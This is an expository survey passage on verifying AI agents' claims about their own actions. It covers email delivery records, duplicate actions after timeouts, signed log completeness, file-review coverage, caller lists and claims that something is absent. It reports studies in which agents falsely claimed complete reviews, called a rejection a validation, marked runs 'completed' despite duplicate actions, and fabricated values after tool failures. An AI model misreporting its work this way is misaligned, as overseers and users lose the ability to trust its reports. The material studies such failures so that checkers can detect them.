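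Another comparison in the paper is misleading because the two methods were tested on sets of runs with different shares of false successes. When each method flagged its most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. The share of false successes in a set equals precision × flag rate / recall, which gives about 7% for the classifier's set (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72) and about 45% for the judge's (0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13). If 45% of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC comparison on tau2-bench doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

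Half of the runs the classifier flagged at that rate were genuine successes. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. It learns how false successes tend to read in one setting and doesn't check the data, so it can help choose which runs to inspect but can't verify any of them.

Most of the models in the study are also old. The tau2-bench agents included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the AppWorld agents included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the strongest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current judges may do better with the same transcripts.

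### Newer judges

The evidence given to a judge still affects how well it grades when the judge is a more recent model. Sanayei and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade 2,586 requirements in personal-assistant tasks. A judge given only the agent's final response had an F1 score of 0.65. The score was 0.92 for a judge that compared the data before and after the run, and 0.96 for SAURON, which also reads the log.

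Model judges can match programmed checks when the question is narrow. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge agreed with programmed checks on 99.87% of the runs. But those checks mostly compare an agent's answer with a known text, number or list, which is much easier than working out from a transcript whether an order exists.

Judges can also report violations that didn't happen. *PROBE* (2026) tested a judge on 207 cases in which an agent might have broken a company policy that requires some interpretation. The judge reported violations in 77% of the cases, while two human annotators found them in 20%. It missed four real violations and raised 121 false alarms. The annotators disagreed on only one case, so vague policies probably don't explain the judge's errors.

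## Claims about effects in systems the checker cannot inspect

When an agent claims "I emailed the finance team", its harness has logged only the request to a mail service and the service's response. The message then passes through servers that somebody else runs, and a person may or may not read it. A checker can open the invoice page and look at the total, but usually has to rely on another party's records to find out what happened to the email.

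### From the tool call to the reader

If an agent sends an email through Microsoft's programming interface for Outlook, the log may show the response "202 Accepted". Microsoft says this means the service has accepted the request but may not have finished processing it. Microsoft lists seven steps in sending a message, and the response comes after the first, when the service has saved a draft in the sender's mailbox. SendGrid, which sends automated email for other companies, warns that it may return the same response for an email it never sends.

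Finding a message in the Sent folder doesn't prove that it was delivered. Microsoft's mail server moves the message there before detecting invalid addresses, so a message to a nonexistent address can still appear as sent. The server then puts a non-delivery report in the sender's inbox, so a checker should also search the inbox.

Each further step needs a record from a different party.

| Step | Whose record could establish it | What remains open |
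|---|---|---|
| The agent requested the email | The harness | Whether the mail service accepted the request |
| The mail service accepted the request | The mail service | Whether it sent the message |
| The recipient's mail system accepted the message | The sender's mail gateway or the recipient's server | Whether a filter diverted it |
| The message reached the inbox | The recipient's mail system | Whether anyone opened it |
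| Somebody opened it | The recipient's email program, if it sends read notifications | Whether the person understood it |
| Somebody replied | The sender's mailbox | Whether the agent describes the reply accurately |

Even a "Delivered" status in a mail log generally establishes only the third step. Nguyen (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explains that the recipient's system may still quarantine the message or move it out of the inbox.

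A checker can't tell from a mail server's final "250 OK" whether every member of a team received an email. The standards body IETF (2025) includes an example in its draft of SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use. A message has three recipients, and the receiving server refuses one because the mailbox doesn't exist, accepts the message for the other two, and ends with "250 OK". A checker who reads only that last line would miss the refusal. In another example, a relay (a server that passes mail along) answers "250 OK" before it has contacted the recipient's server.

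Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how agents in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, used real email. Four Claude models from 2025 attempted about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. One charity, Heifer International, rejected the agents' tool, but one agent told the others that the charity had "validated" it. In later emails, agents claimed that the charity was deploying the tool globally. A checker could have refuted these claims by reading the rejections in the agents' own mailboxes.

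### The right version and the right destination

Other outside services can also acknowledge a request without completing it. When an agent claims "I paid the supplier", the payment service's response shows only that it accepted the instruction. The supplier's bank can confirm that the money arrived. For an order placed with another firm, the best record is usually that firm's order list.

For deployments, the checker also has to establish which version of the software the evidence is about. In one of the SWE-chat cases from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. A health check shows only that some version is responding, so the checker should also read the revision number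 from the running service and compare it with the commit that contains the fix.

A similar mistake explains the case, mentioned under code edits, in which an agent reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository. The agent had passed 225 tests and its push had succeeded, but the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried another branch name, which also left the pull request unchanged. It next pushed to the contributor's copy of the project and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the right commit. This read-back, which the first report had lacked, queried the destination instead of the push command's output.

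### When no answer arrives

When an agent emails the finance team and the mail service doesn't respond in time, the harness logs a timeout. The email may have gone out, may still be in a queue, or may never go out. The team may get two copies if the agent sends it again, or none if it doesn't.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for email, billing, deployment and other office work. The simulation software determined what actually happened behind each failure and recorded every effect. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once, and duplicates were more common without that instruction. The table shows the results for the six strongest models.

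| What had happened | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service had acted, but its answer got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress | A timeout | 56% |
| The network had delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The agents handled lost answers well because they usually did a read-back before trying again. But a read-back can come too early. If the mail service takes 90 seconds to process a request and sent messages take another 120 seconds to appear in a search, an agent that searches after two minutes finds nothing and sends a second email, although the first has already gone out. All 123 episodes in which an agent faced such a delayed request and waited at least a minute before repeating it ended in a duplicate.

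Li proves that more careful checking can't solve this problem by itself. The proof compares a world in which the request never takes effect with one in which it takes effect after a very long delay. Every read-back gives the same result in both worlds until the delay ends. An agent that always finishes the task in the first world must eventually repeat the request. If the delay in the second world lasts past that point, the agent repeats the request there too, and both requests take effect. The proof assumes that the agent can rely only on its observations and that the service treats each request as new.

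A known limit on the delay removes the difficulty. If a service finishes every request within Δ seconds, and effects become visible within another λ seconds, an empty read-back shows that a request made at time t₀ failed only if the checker looks after

t₀ + Δ + λ.

Until Δ has passed, an empty result leaves the claim undecidable, but few services publish Δ. In Li's simulation with delays of up to two hours, even waiting an hour before checking achieved exactly-once results in only 84% of episodes.

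A better remedy is an idempotency key, a code that the sender attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives repeatedly. When Li let every service accept such keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. But the agent has to reuse the same key when it retries. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that whether it does can depend on the prompt's wording. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called another available key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called that key a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always reused the valid key.

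A checker seldom learns about duplicates from the agent. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent finished with the status "completed". Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw only an ordinary success, so not every such report was careless. The tool-call log can miss duplicates too. Some software repeats failed requests without notifying the model, so the log may show one call where the service received several. To find duplicates, the checker needs the service's own list of what it did.

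### One claim in five states of evidence

The three emails in the first section come from an invented case by Zhao and colleagues, which has five states of evidence. The claim is that a signed-in person approved in advance the recipient and attachment of every document the agent emailed outside the firm in March.

| State | Evidence | Verdict on the email | What it allows for the March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
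| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | No email to judge | Undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| B | All three records agree, and the server logged the approval four seconds before delivery | Met the policy | Undecidable until the checker has matched every other email |
| C | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log holds no permission | Violated the policy | Contradicted |
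| D | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from its account | Undecidable for the fourth | Undecidable |

In State E, the server holds no permission for the fourth email, so the agent violated the policy if it sent that email. But a person may have sent it from the same account. The checker could have determined whether the agent sent it if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

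### Three conditions for supporting the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that a checker can't support such a claim unless the evidence meets three conditions. They assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their own records but never invent any. They also assume that outside parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems, that the agent and its team can't alter those records, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

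The proofs all use the idea behind Li's argument about timeouts. Suppose two histories would leave identical records, but the claim is true in only one of them. A checker who reads only those records must give the same verdict in both cases, so either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them. The only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Supporting such a claim therefore requires an independent record that covers every relevant action. For example, an agent might claim that a person approved every email it sent in a month, when it sent one without approval and left it out of its log. If no outside record would have captured that email, the evidence looks the same as it would if the claim were true.

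The approval also has to cover each action's arguments, here the recipient and the attachment. If the server recorded only that somebody approved "send email", a checker can't tell whether that person approved this message or a different one.

Finally, the checker has to test the log's completeness separately from its integrity. Suppose the agent's log has three entries, e₁, e₂ and e₃, and a hash chain links them:

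h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

Here H is the hash function, and the agent signs h₃. If anyone changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. But if the agent sent a fourth email and never logged it, the three hashes and the signature would be the same, so the log would still pass verification. An outside party with a copy of h₃ could detect later changes to the three entries, but could not detect that an email was never logged.

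The firm would need to meet these conditions and also make sure that no email could bypass the gateway. The assumption that nobody invents entries matters most for State C, where the agent's own log is the evidence that it sent the email, and that evidence would be weaker if a harness could invent entries. The limits on support would remain, because invented entries only create more histories that fit the same records. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real claims.

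### Comparing separately written records

A checker should match the agent's log against the gateway's log in both directions. An entry in the agent's log without a matching delivery may be an email that the agent invented or that failed to send, and a delivery without a matching entry may be an email that the agent left out. Matching on recipient, attachment hash and time works better than counting, because the totals would still be equal if the agent left out one email and invented another. The two records must also have separate origins, because a dashboard that copies the agent's log adds no independent evidence.

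*Hearsay* describes a test of this method on coding agents. A program outside the harness recorded the traffic with the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers fixed their matching rules in advance, then compared this record with the harness's own log in both directions. They detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no entry in the 84 unaltered logs as invented. They also found calls missing from 15 of those unaltered logs, all of which the harness had in fact dropped. Models that read only the harness's log did much worse, though on a different set of runs. The one with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the altered logs.

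The researchers also built a harness that changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it. The false result appeared in both the harness's log and the recorded model traffic, so comparing the two would not have revealed the change. A separate record of the test program's exit status exposed it in all 11 runs where it occurred. For an email, though, such a record would end with the mail service's response, so the checker would still need the service's own record to confirm delivery.

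### What simulated services can show

Letting a model in training send real emails or payments could harm people, so developers often use simulated services. In a simulation, a checker can compare each claim with a complete list of effects. Researchers can also repeat the same timeout both when the action took effect and when it didn't, as Li did. This is rarely possible with a real bank or mail provider.

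But the designers decide how the services fail. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) checked 72 data changes reported as successful in AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps, and all 72 had taken effect. An agent trained only on services like these would gain little from read-backs, since every success message would be accurate.

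To study false confirmations, the researchers had to create them by undoing a change in the database but leaving its success message in the agent's history. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 45% when the message correctly reported a failure. Even an accurate confirmation doesn't show that the agent did the right thing. In another simulated environment, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, but in 393 of them it held a wrong value that a confirmation had correctly reported as saved.

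Li's duplicate rates likewise depend on how long the simulated delays lasted and which services accepted keys, both of which Li chose, so they are not estimates of how often agents send duplicate emails in real offices. Li's proof doesn't depend on those choices and applies to any real service that meets its assumptions.

Real systems also produce situations a designer may not have anticipated. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents real email accounts and let twenty researchers interact with the agents for two weeks. One agent tried to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the information was gone. A simulated service with a working delete function would not have produced this failure, and one that accepted any plausible address would have counted most of the AI Village's 300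 emails as sent.

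## Claims to have covered everything

A checker needs records from outside the company to verify "I emailed the finance team". The evidence for "I reviewed all 40 files in the module" is usually in the agent's own trajectory, because the text of every file it reads comes back as a tool result. The difficult part is accounting for all 40 files, since the claim is false if the agent never opened one of them.

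### Listing the files and counting

To check a claim that an agent read every file in a module, the checker needs a list of files that didn't come from the agent. If the agent's first search missed a subfolder, it may read all 40 files on its own list and still miss three of the module's 43. The checker can get the list from Git, as of the starting commit, and then decide whether tests and generated files count as part of the module.

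The checker also has to define what counts as covering a file. Then

coverage = (listed files that meet the definition) / (all listed files).

Suppose the list does have 40 files, and the tool results contain the full text of 31, a few lines from six others that turned up in a search, and nothing from the remaining three. The claim is false whether covering a file means reading at least one line of it, which puts coverage at 37/40 (92.5%), or reading the whole file, which puts it at 31/40 (77.5%).

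A check of coverage should count the text that came back, not the files named in the commands. A command that prints ten files may return only the first three before the harness cuts off the output. A search across all 40 files returns lines only from those with a match, so the agent sees no text from the rest.

If the log has no record of an agent reading a file, that contradicts its claim to have read every file only if the log is complete. If a subagent may have read the file and nobody saved the subagent's log, the claim can't be confirmed or refuted.

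### Opened, read and understood

"I reviewed the file" can mean that the agent opened it, that it read every line, or that it understood what it read. A checker can verify the first two from a log. Understanding isn't logged, so the checker has to test it indirectly, for instance by planting a known defect and seeing whether the agent reports it.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured all three. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks:

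| Task | Files that count | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

They ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to hide anything. Each of the eight proprietary models can process all the files in any one task at once.

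A file counted as "touched" if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file of the task. The line had to be unique because many files share the same opening lines, which don't show which file the agent saw. This criterion is very lenient, since an agent that saw one such line of a 500-line file got credit for the file.

Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). For each of these runs, a language model read the agent's final message, its saved reports and the list of untouched files, then classified what the agent had told the user.

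| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| It left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| It touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |

These counts imply that at most 47% of claims of full coverage in this test were true. That figure assumes the agents claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they touched every file, which would make 366 of 775 claims true.

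In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". It missed one of the four defects, which was in a file it had not opened.

Other reports were misleading but contained no false sentence. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. A checker who tests only explicit claims would miss such cases. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6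 Luna.

### What the planted defects show

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. This doesn't show that the false claims caused the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. A false claim does harm because it gives the user no reason to look further, whereas an agent that says it left 113 proofs unread tells the user where to look.

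The biggest factor in whether agents reported a defect was whether they had read the relevant lines. Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues recorded every line a reader would need to identify each defect. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had received all those lines, and 1.8% when any were missing. So a report of a planted defect is strong evidence that the agent read that passage. A missed defect is weaker evidence that it didn't, because agents also missed about one in six defects when they had read all the relevant lines.

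These figures also help explain why agents that touched every file still missed nearly a third of the defects. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent had read less than half the lines. If "reviewed" means the agent read every line unique to a file, only 19.3% of all runs qualify.

Some agents read a defect and still certified the file. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, the model's approving reports restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. In these reports, the model also claimed that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text. If so, the log would confirm that the model read the proof, even though a claim to have checked it line by line would be false.

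### Splitting the work among subagents

An obvious remedy is to divide the files among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half. They counted a file as touched if any agent had seen a unique line from it.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
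| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, which is right for the incomplete runs. But subagents left far fewer runs incomplete, so the number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 of 600 runs (46%) to 183 (about 31%). A user who only wants fewer false impressions would be better off with subagents.

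One possible reason the rate is higher among incomplete runs is that the main agent repeats a subagent's report without knowing about the gap. Smyth and colleagues point out that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### How far the figures generalize

OverclaimBench has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They chose large collections in which the evidence for many defects was spread across several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. The 67.9% therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and they warn against generalizing it to all of agents' work. The models may also have suspected they were being tested and behaved differently.

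The judge model classified each of the 774 reports eight times, and its classification was the same every time for 91.1% of them. It could still have repeated the same mistake each time. The count of untouched files doesn't depend on a judge.

Rates are lower in other settings. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, but it counted only severe cases, and most real sessions probably don't involve reading hundreds of files. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long cases on behalf of patients, 233 of the 717 reports that clearly claimed completion (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Most incomplete runs (744 of 1,053) ended because the agent declared itself finished, not because it ran out of time.

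### "All callers updated"

Suppose the invoice agent replaces an old rounding function and reports "I updated all callers", meaning every place in the code that calls the old function. The list of callers can be long. For example, *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) includes a restructuring of NASA flight software that required coordinated changes in 244 files. The list may also be incomplete without anyone knowing, unlike a list of the files in a folder.

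Apart from a text search, the usual way to build it is with a static call graph, a map of which functions call which others. A tool computes the map by reading the code without running it. Like a parser, the tool can miss calls where the program picks the function while running.

*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a short Java example. The program stores the name "Target" in a variable and passes it to `Class.forName`, which loads the class with that name. The program then calls the class's `hello` function. OPAL, a widely used tool, omits this call from its graph without warning, because it can resolve only names written directly into the `Class.forName` call. A text search for "hello" would find this call, so it makes sense to use both methods. Neither would find it if the program built the function's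 name while running.

Rafieian and colleagues compared the graphs from three such tools with recordings of the programs as they ran, and found 1,459 calls that had happened but were missing from the graphs. They used only programs with at least one missing call, so this count doesn't give an error rate. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps and found that the tools missed, on average, 61% of the functions that the apps executed. One common reason is that Android itself calls many of an app's functions. For example, when the app's code calls `execute`, Android calls the app's `doInBackground`, which no line of the app's own code calls.

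Recording a running program doesn't produce a complete list either. Samhi and colleagues fed each app random inputs for five minutes, and this reached only 8% of its functions on average.

A checker can combine the text search, the call graph and the recording into one list of callers, but the list may miss some. Any listed caller that still uses the old function contradicts the claim. If every listed caller is up to date, the claim could still be false because of callers missing from the list. To help find these, Rafieian and colleagues modified the tools to print a warning wherever they meet a pattern they can't follow. They estimate that the warnings cover 74% to 92% of the missing calls in programs not used to develop the warnings. The checker can then read the code at each warning by hand.

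The agent could also make a narrower claim that a checker can fully verify, such as "I updated the 17 callers that a search for the function's name found."

### When nobody has the full list

In research tasks there may be no list to start from. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) contains requests such as finding every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that began in 2024. The agent has no signal that it has found the last one, and neither does anyone checking its answer. Jeong (2026) notes in *Ko-WideSearch* that confirming that a list is complete takes far more work than checking a single answer.

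Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied 215 questions that each state at least three conditions the answer has to meet. This case is partly checkable because the conditions form a short list, although the possible answers don't. The researchers call it "illusory completion" when an agent treats a question as solved while at least one condition is still unverified or violated.

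To detect it, a language model goes through the trajectory and keeps a table. For each possible answer and each condition, it records whether the search results confirm the condition, refute it or leave it open, and whether the agent has affirmed it, denied it or not addressed it. Comparing the two entries reveals four patterns:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent states that a condition holds, but nothing it found confirms this.
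- **Overlooked refutation:** a search result contradicts the condition, and the agent doesn't reject the answer.
- **Stagnation:** the agent makes no progress on an open condition for at least three steps and then answers anyway.
- **Premature exit:** the agent answers without ever having addressed a condition.

The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but in 52.1% of its runs it gave an answer with at least one condition unconfirmed or refuted. About a third of its correct answers had this problem, so checking only the final answer would not have revealed it. Some of these agents may have known the missing fact from training, but the claim "I verified every condition" would still be unsupported.

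Ko and colleagues also tried showing agents the state of each condition while they worked. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the share of insufficiently verified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Simply forcing the same agent to keep searching reduced that share almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, showing the conditions made little difference (52.1% to 51.4%). *SearchAtlas* (2026) later proposed a related measure, the share of a question's conditions addressed by the searches that led to the answer.

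None of this helps verify a claim to have considered every candidate. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shop for the best product on simulated sites that steer buyers toward worse ones. The agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product while a better one was further down. Here a checker can at least compare the number of pages the agent viewed with the total.

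Without any total, a checker might ask the agent to estimate how much it has found. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, tested such estimates by using long documents as stand-ins for a complete set of information. Agents had to find as many passages of a hidden Wikipedia article as they could, and the best found 42.5% of them. In a separate test, models saw part of an article and estimated what share they had. For four of the six models, the estimates were less accurate than always guessing the average. Even for the best estimator, gpt-oss-120b, a range that contains the true share 90% of the time has to extend 38 percentage points in each direction. If it estimates that it has found half, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. (The models were small or old, and newer ones may estimate better.)

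A checker usually can't settle the claim "I found all the relevant studies" unless somebody disproves it by finding one that the agent missed. A checker can verify claims about which databases the agent searched, which queries it used, and how many results it opened.

### Auditing a sample

A program can check a log in seconds to see whether the agent opened all 40 files, so there is no reason to check only a sample. Sampling is useful when a person has to spend time on each file, for instance rereading it to see whether the agent's notes on it are right.

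If the agent skipped k of N files and the checker examines n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one skipped file is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no skipped file. With three of 40 files skipped and a sample of ten,

P = 1 − C(37, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.59.

The checker would miss the problem about 41% of the time.

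| Files skipped (of 40) | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 59% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A clean sample of ten of the 40 files is good evidence that the agent skipped fewer than ten, because a sample would come out clean only about 4% of the time if the agent had skipped ten or more. It is very weak evidence that the agent skipped none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped file, the checker needs to sample 25 files if the agent skipped three, and 38 if it skipped only one.

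The formula assumes that the checker will recognize a skipped file when examining it, and that the agent couldn't predict the sample. The checker should therefore draw the sample after the agent delivers its report.

Sampling is also much better at refuting a claim of full coverage than at finding what the agent missed. Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of the payments service but had skipped 46. A random sample of ten files would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one skipped file, but less than a 5% chance of including the file with the missed defect.

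## Claims that something is absent or did not happen

When the invoice agent reports "Nothing else calls the old function", it is making a claim about something it did not find. Suppose the old function's name is `round_line`, and the agent looked for remaining calls with this command:

```
grep -rn "round_line(" billing/
billing/money.py:14:def round_line(amount):
```

The program `grep` prints every line that contains the given text. It searched the folder `billing` and printed only the line that defines the function. A checker can therefore confirm the claim "My search found no calls" from the log. But the agent claimed that there are no calls, which is false. The script `scripts/month_end.py` contains `map(round_line, amounts)`, which applies the old function to a list of amounts. The search missed this call because the script is outside `billing`. It would have missed it inside `billing`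 too, because it looked for the function's name followed by a parenthesis.

If an agent claims that no calls remain, a single remaining call contradicts the claim, however carefully the agent searched. To support the claim, a checker needs evidence that the search would have found a call if there had been one.

### How a search can miss something that exists

| Problem | Invented example | What a checker can look at |
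|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | The agent searches for `round_line(`, but a script passes the function by name | The exact search text, and other ways to write a call |
| Wrong directory | The agent searches only `billing` | The folder in the command, or the one the agent was working in |
| Missing permission | The agent's account can't open the finance team's folder | Error messages and the exit status |
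| Truncated output | The harness passes on 100 lines, and the only call is on line 140 | The full output |
| Time window too short | The agent looks for failed exports in the last hour, but exports run at night | The start and end of the period searched |
| Unlogged events | The export program logs failures only in a detailed mode that nobody turned on | Whether a failure would have left an entry |

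Default settings can also narrow a search. For example, ripgrep, an alternative to `grep`, by default skips hidden files and files that Git ignores.

Permission problems are easy to overlook because agents often write commands that discard error messages. Suppose an agent looks for a settings file with `find / -name rounding.conf 2>/dev/null`, where `2>/dev/null` discards the errors. If the agent's account can't read the folder that holds the file, `find` skips the folder and prints nothing, just as it would if the file didn't exist. The exit status would still show the error, unless the agent piped the output into another command. For `grep`, a status of 1 means that it found nothing and 2 means that something went wrong, so a checker shouldn't treat every status other than 0 as a failure.

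Agents tend to report a failed lookup honestly if the tool's response signals the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response signaled the failure. One added sentence in the prompt that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. If a tool returns an empty list instead of an error, the agent gets no sign of the failure and can easily report "There are no failed exports".

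*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool often can't warn that it missed something, because it can't detect the miss. Some search tools also never return an empty result, because they rank passages by how well they fit the query and return the best few. In that study, the tool still returned the usual number of passages after the researchers had deleted the answer from its index. With such a tool, a checker has to read the passages to find out whether the search succeeded.

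Agents may also act as if nothing exists beyond what a lookup shows them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as canceling a reservation when two reservations matched the name. If the search omits the second match, its output is the same as if there were only one, so an agent will go ahead without asking equally often either way. When the search included the second match in its count but didn't list it, most of 36 earlier agents still acted on the one they could see. Most stopped when the search listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the counted record and then never went ahead. A lookup that reports the total number of matches therefore makes a claim like "There was only one reservation" much easier to check.

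A checker can test a search by seeing whether it finds something known to exist. The output above contains the definition of `round_line`, which shows that `grep` ran, could read that file and was given the right spelling. If the output had been empty while the function was still in the folder, the search would have been faulty. They can also repeat the agent's search on the starting commit, where export.py still called the function.

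### When a missing record means "false"

If a company's payroll database lists every employee, anyone missing from it is not an employee. This reasoning uses the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a record as false and is safe only if the record is complete. The open-world assumption treats anything missing as unknown.

The closed-world assumption doesn't work well for an agent on a computer, because the agent would conclude that every file it hasn't seen doesn't exist. The open-world assumption doesn't work well either, since the agent could never conclude that a file is missing, even after listing the whole folder.

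Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, described a compromise for an early software agent that carried out tasks by running Unix commands. It treated only certain parts of its world as closed. One database held facts, such as "paper.tex is in the folder /tex". Another held statements of local closed-world knowledge, written LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern such as "file f is in /tex". LCW(Φ) means that

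every true instance of Φ is in the database of facts.

To find out whether a statement is true, the agent follows three steps:

1. If the statement is in the database of facts, the agent uses the value recorded there.
2. If it isn't, but the agent has local closed-world knowledge that covers it, the statement is false.
3. Otherwise, it is unknown.

Suppose the agent runs `ls -a` in /tex and gets paper.tex and proofs.tex. The command lists every file in the folder, so the agent records both files and, in a second database, that it knows all the files in /tex. It can then conclude that /tex contains no file named foo. But it can't conclude the same about /papers, because it has never listed that folder. Without the second database, the agent would have to record the absence of every possible file name separately, and there are infinitely many.

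Golden and colleagues let the agent draw this conclusion only under certain conditions. For example, it must have permission to read the folder. The option `-a` also matters, because plain `ls` leaves out files whose names begin with a dot. A checker can apply similar conditions to the claim "There is no rounding.conf in the exports folder":

| What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `ls -a exports/` ran without an error, and its complete output doesn't include the file | Supported for that moment |
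| `ls exports/*.py` ran, and its output doesn't include the file | Undecidable, because the command lists only Python files |
| `ls -a exports/` returned "Permission denied" | Undecidable |
| `ls -a exports/` didn't show the file, but the agent then ran a script that may create settings files | Undecidable for the end of the run |

None of these commands could support the broader claim that the file doesn't exist anywhere on the machine.

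An agent can lose local closed-world knowledge through its own actions. If it knows the length of every file in a folder and then compresses one, it no longer knows all the lengths. The same happens if it moves a file of unknown length into the folder, but not if it moves a file out. Similarly, if the invoice agent searches for calls to `round_line` and then merges a colleague's work, it has to search the changed files again. It doesn't have to search again after deleting a file, because a deletion can't add a call.

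Changes made by others are harder to handle because the method assumes that nothing changes without the agent's knowledge. That assumption can fail, so Golden and colleagues gave the working agent's beliefs expiration times.

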